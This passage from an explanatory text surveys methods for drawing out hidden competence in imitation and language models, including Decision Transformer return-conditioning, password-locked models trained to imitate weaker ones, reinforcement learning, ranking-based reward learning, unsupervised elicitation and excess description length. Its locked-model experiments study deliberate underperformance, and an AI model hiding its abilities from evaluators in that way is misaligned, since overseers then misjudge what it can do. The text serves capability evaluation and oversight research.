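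## How hidden competence can be drawn out

An evaluator who suspects that an imitation model can do better than it shows can try several methods. Changing the prompt requires very little from the evaluator. Other methods require good demonstrations, a way to recognize good answers, a ranking of poor demonstrations, or access to the model's internals.

### Asking for more skill

After mixed-skill training, a user can often get stronger behavior by raising the skill setting. The effect of raising it above any level in the training data is less clear. Maia-3's rating formula, for example, would accept 4000, a rating no human has reached, but the training data contained no games at that rating.

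Researchers have studied this question mostly with models that take a desired score as input. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained such a model on recordings of video game play and simulated robots. At each step, the model receives the current situation and the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward still to come, and learns to predict the next action. During training, the return-to-go is the reward the recorded player went on to earn. After training, the user sets it to the score they want, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

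In one example, the model had to find the shortest route through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for each step before it reached the goal. It had learned only from random walks, yet it took the shortest route when the researchers asked for the highest possible return at each point. None of its demonstrators knew the shortest route, but with enough random walks, some take it by luck, and asking for a high return leads the model to imitate those.

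On the Atari game Breakout, where 100 is a professional player's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 267.5, and the same network without the return input averaged 138.9. On the Atari game Qbert, the return input made no real difference (15.4 with it, 17.3 without). Chen and colleagues also trained plain imitation models on only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the recorded steps. On most of the robot tasks, the Decision Transformer did about as well as the best of these models. Asking for a high return therefore seems to work largely by making the model imitate the better part of its data.

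Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what such a model does with unlimited data. If the demonstrators choose action *a* in situation *s* with probability β(*a* | *s*), a model asked for return *g* chooses it with probability

β(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*g* | *s*).

This is the same calculation that earlier raised the knight move's share to 0.67 among the games Black didn't lose. If no demonstrator earned *g*, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine what the model does.

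Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds optimal play if actions have fully predictable results, the best possible return occurs in the data, and the user asks for exactly that return. If results are random with probability up to ε, the model can fall short of the requested return by up to

ε(1/α + 2)*H*²,

where α is the share of recorded attempts that earned the return and *H* is the number of steps. The rarer the requested return, the weaker the guarantee.

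Asking a model for a high reward can fail when rewards depend on luck. Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between a safe action that always yields a reward of 0.9 and a gamble that yields 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. Only the gamble ever yields 1, so a model asked for 1 always gambles and averages 0.1, while a model asked for 0.9 takes the safe action. In chess, a model trained on novices' games and asked for a win might bring the queen out early, because novices often fall for it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user wants. When the two match, the paper finds that imitating successes is a cautious improvement, which changes behavior little if the actions have little influence on success.

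These models also can't, in general, combine a good start from one attempt with a good finish from another, even with unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the amount of data needed grows tenfold with every two extra steps. Methods that estimate the value of individual actions avoid this problem, because they only need each step to appear somewhere in the data.

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested what happens when models are asked for a higher return than any in their training data. They compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current situation and the desired average reward. On a simulated walking robot with mostly poor training data, RvS improved as the requested return rose, peaked near the best return in the data, then got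 much worse. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady. They suspected that it was ignoring the impossible request, since its attention layers can ignore the return. When they merged the return with the situation so that the network couldn't ignore it, its performance also fell sharply.

On the game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues did get scores above the best in the data by asking for them, but usually the model either ignored such requests or played worse because of them. This counts somewhat against Sutskever's hope that a model of ordinary people could predict a much wiser person, although these networks are far smaller and narrower than the language models he had in mind.

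### A few good demonstrations

If no known prompt brings out the skill, an evaluator can fine-tune the model on examples of good work. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how many such examples their password-locked models need to stop imitating a weaker model and answer well without the password.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations | Number needed to recover most of the skill |
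|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek Coder, 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Often one |
| Competition math | Deepseek Math, 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions | Often one |
| Explaining a bug | Deepseek Coder, 7B | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations | Often one, but a gap remains |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers | A few hundred |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions need more examples because each answer is only a letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorize. Each word of a written solution shows the model which kind of author to imitate. The gap remained on the bug explanations, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. It nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model imitated when given the password.

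Demonstrations from one area of math also restored performance in the others. When the researchers locked a single model on both code and math, demonstrations of one helped unlock the other, often even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations were less effective. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which were often wrong, the models became better than Llama-7B but stayed below their performance with the password, regardless of the number of examples. An evaluator who fine-tunes a new model on an older model's answers could therefore underestimate the new model's capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic used this kind of fine-tuning when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities.

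Fine-tuning on the *weak* model's answers also slightly improved two of the four locked models, though those answers contained no better behavior to imitate. Some of the gain from good demonstrations may therefore come from disturbing the lock, but the researchers found that this could explain only a small part of the gain.

### Whether the lock was too easy

Fine-tuning that hides a capability might be unusually easy to undo. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few steps of further training on a related task can bring the hidden capability back.

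Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small models that were locked from the start. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions, drawn from a set of 32, to four numbers. Without the password, the model had to behave as if 16 of the functions did nothing. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned all the functions before being locked, but both kinds needed few demonstrations.

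This makes the result less dependent on strong-first training but doesn't extend it to weak-only training, because half of the training data still paired a password with the right answers. The locking process also made the strong behavior prominent, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a capability nobody deliberately hid might be harder to bring out.

Later studies looked at ordinary pretrained models rather than locked ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes. That is far too little to store a course in mathematics, so most of what the models needed must already have been in them.

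### Recognizing good answers

When an evaluator can't write a good answer but can recognize one, for example by running a program to see whether it works, reinforcement learning replaces demonstrations. In the simplest version Greenblatt and colleagues used, expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems without the password, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts. They repeated this 50 times.

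Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill on code and bug explanations, provided that the weak behavior was initially right often enough. If a locked model solves 5% of problems, 640 attempts produce about 32 correct solutions, so half of the 64 solutions it trains on are correct. If it solves one in ten thousand, 50 rounds of 640 attempts would produce only about three. Models locked to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at math, did much worse on math because they rarely produced correct solutions to reinforce. A model locked to produce random text never improved.

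Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of middling quality before the reinforcement learning helped a lot. A more detailed score also sped up learning. But on code, where another model assigned this score, performance eventually fell because the highest-scoring programs weren't always correct.

This method suits chess, where the rules determine who won, although a long run could also teach the network to play better.

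### Ranking poor demonstrations

An evaluator who can't describe good play may still recognize the better of two poor games. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method that needs only such rankings.

It trains a network to give each moment of a demonstration a reward. If the rewards for two demonstrations add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the second is better is

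exp(*R*₂) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

Training adjusts the rewards so that this formula matches the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trains a separate agent to maximize the learned reward.

Suppose three people drive a car 10, 20 and 30 meters before crashing, and the evaluator ranks the longer drives higher. A reward of 0.1 per meter gives totals of 1, 2 and 3, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the second drive ranks above the first, which agrees with the evaluator. A 100-meter drive would total 10, so an agent that practices to increase its reward will learn to drive farther than the best demonstrator. On Atari games and simulated robots, Brown and colleagues' agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

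Asking a Decision Transformer for 100 meters probably wouldn't work, because nobody in its data drove that far. T-REX uses the demonstrations only to infer the goal, and the agent learns how to achieve it by practicing. The result shows that weak demonstrations can contain enough information to identify better behavior, but not that a model trained to imitate them would know that behavior, since the agent learned it afterwards.

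The reward may also be wrong outside the range of the demonstrations. If longer drives ranked higher only because the drivers were going faster, the agent might learn to speed.

### Getting labels from the model itself

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can try to find the better answer directly. The changes Jiao and colleagues made to Maia-2 required someone to work out which fact about the position mattered, but Karvonen's skill vector for Chess-GPT required only games sorted by the players' strength.

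Other methods need no labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training examples. Their method searches for labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. If *y*ᵢ is the label for example *x*ᵢ, the search tries to maximize

α Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions).

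The second term stops the search from labeling everything true, since two different answers to the same math problem can't both be right. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and sometimes ones that lower it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then prompt or fine-tune the model with the resulting labels.

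Training a model on its own labels worked as well as training it on correct ones, both for questions about common misconceptions and for checking math solutions. Another test had the model pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with its own labels, the same as with correct ones, but did worse when prompted with the people's labels. It therefore had a skill those people lacked, and their labels were too poor to bring it out fully.

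The method fails when nothing points the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues invented an evaluator who prefers any poem containing the word "sun", and the method did no better than guessing. That failure is understandable, since nothing in the poems reveals that preference. It would be more worrying if the method found a consistent concept other than the one the evaluator wanted.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that this happens easily. The methods they tested included probes trained on easy questions and contrast-consistent search, which is related to Wen and colleagues' method but takes less compute. When they added a remark to math problems saying that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding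 extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When they asked whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

The methods also had trouble when almost all the examples were of one kind. Canavan and colleagues tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones using training sets that were at least 99% safe. The only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. When the researchers mixed math with political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the math. Combining several methods helped only in some cases.

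### Telling elicitation from teaching

When a model improves after fine-tuning, it may have already had the skill or it may have just learned it. Its score before fine-tuning doesn't show which, because a model with a hidden skill can score the same as one without the skill. Researchers can find out by training a comparable model that is known to lack the skill. If the first model needs one example and the second needs thousands to reach the same score, the first already had most of the skill.

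Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a more precise measure than the number of examples. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on the *i*th training example just before it trains on that example, and *L* its average loss on new examples at the end. The *excess description length* is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − *nL*,

where *n* is the number of training examples. It measures how much useful information the model took from them.

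Two hypothetical models start by guessing among four answers, with a loss of 1.39 nats. The first already has the skill, and one example permanently lowers its loss to 0.10. Its EDL is 1.29 nats, or about 1.9 bits. The second has to learn the skill, and its loss falls steadily to 0.10 over 1,000 examples. Its EDL is about 640 nats, or 930 bits, which is 500 times as much.

Donoway and colleagues also explain how so little information can have such a large effect. If a model already contains 1,024 ways of answering, such as those of different novices and experts, picking one takes only 10 bits. A multiple-choice answer with four options provides at most 2 bits, so the choice takes at least five such answers. One long solution can provide all 10 bits. This fits the pattern in the password-locked models, although those models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples, so training probably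 uses the information far less efficiently than it could.

*Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on several families of language models, with tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. The study varied whether models had relevant knowledge beforehand and found that this caused the difference.

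The measure has some pitfalls:

- A model may improve quickly at first just by learning the format of the answers, so evaluators should score only the answer itself.
- EDL depends on the training method, including settings such as the learning rate, so both models need the same one.
- Some skills have many parts, and a model being taught may improve little until it has seen most of them. With 100 equally common parts, it takes about 520 random examples on average to see them all.

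For imitation models, the choice of comparison model matters most. Suppose Maia 1100 needs 50 examples to learn to spot a tactic that novices miss, and an untrained network needs 50,000. Maia 1100 may have needed fewer only because it already knew how the pieces move, which the untrained network also had to learn. A better comparison would be a network trained on the same novices' games, without any in which the tactic could have occurred. If that network also needed about 50 examples, Maia 1100 was well prepared to learn the tactic but didn't already know it.

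### When nobody can demonstrate or check the answer

Each of these methods gets harder to use as the model's hidden skill exceeds people's own. People can't demonstrate answers better than their own, and the results with Llama-7B suggest that adding more of their flawed examples won't solve this. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever answers convince people, and rankings fail once people can't tell which of two answers is better.

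Methods without labels are then the main option left, along with training on easier problems that people can check. The blog experiment shows that methods without labels can bring out a skill beyond that of the people involved. But the researchers could tell that the method had worked because they knew who had written each post. A wrong concept can produce answers that are just as confident and consistent as those from the right one. Canavan and colleagues point out that without information like the researchers had, a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

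Capability evaluations are therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. If a locked model writes good code after one demonstration, it almost certainly already had the ability. But if it still writes bad code after a hundred, the demonstrations may have been too poor, or the skill may not have been prominent enough for them to bring out. An evaluator who only prompted Greenblatt and colleagues' coding model would have measured roughly the ability of Pythia-1B. Adding a correct example to the prompt might not have helped, since the researchers trained their multiple-choice model to keep giving weak answers even when shown one.

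Greenblatt and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on good demonstrations even when only a few are available. An evaluator can also first try a method on a password-locked model, where the hidden skill is known. Failure there would be a clear warning about the method, but success would be weaker evidence that it works, because skills hidden by a password may be easier to draw out than skills hidden naturally.

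It also matters whether the evaluation brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can get a dangerous skill that takes one example to bring out, but fewer people can get one that takes thousands of expert examples. Evaluators should therefore report the amount and quality of the data they used along with the score. Fine-tuning on a few examples still won't show what the model could do with better tools or much more training.
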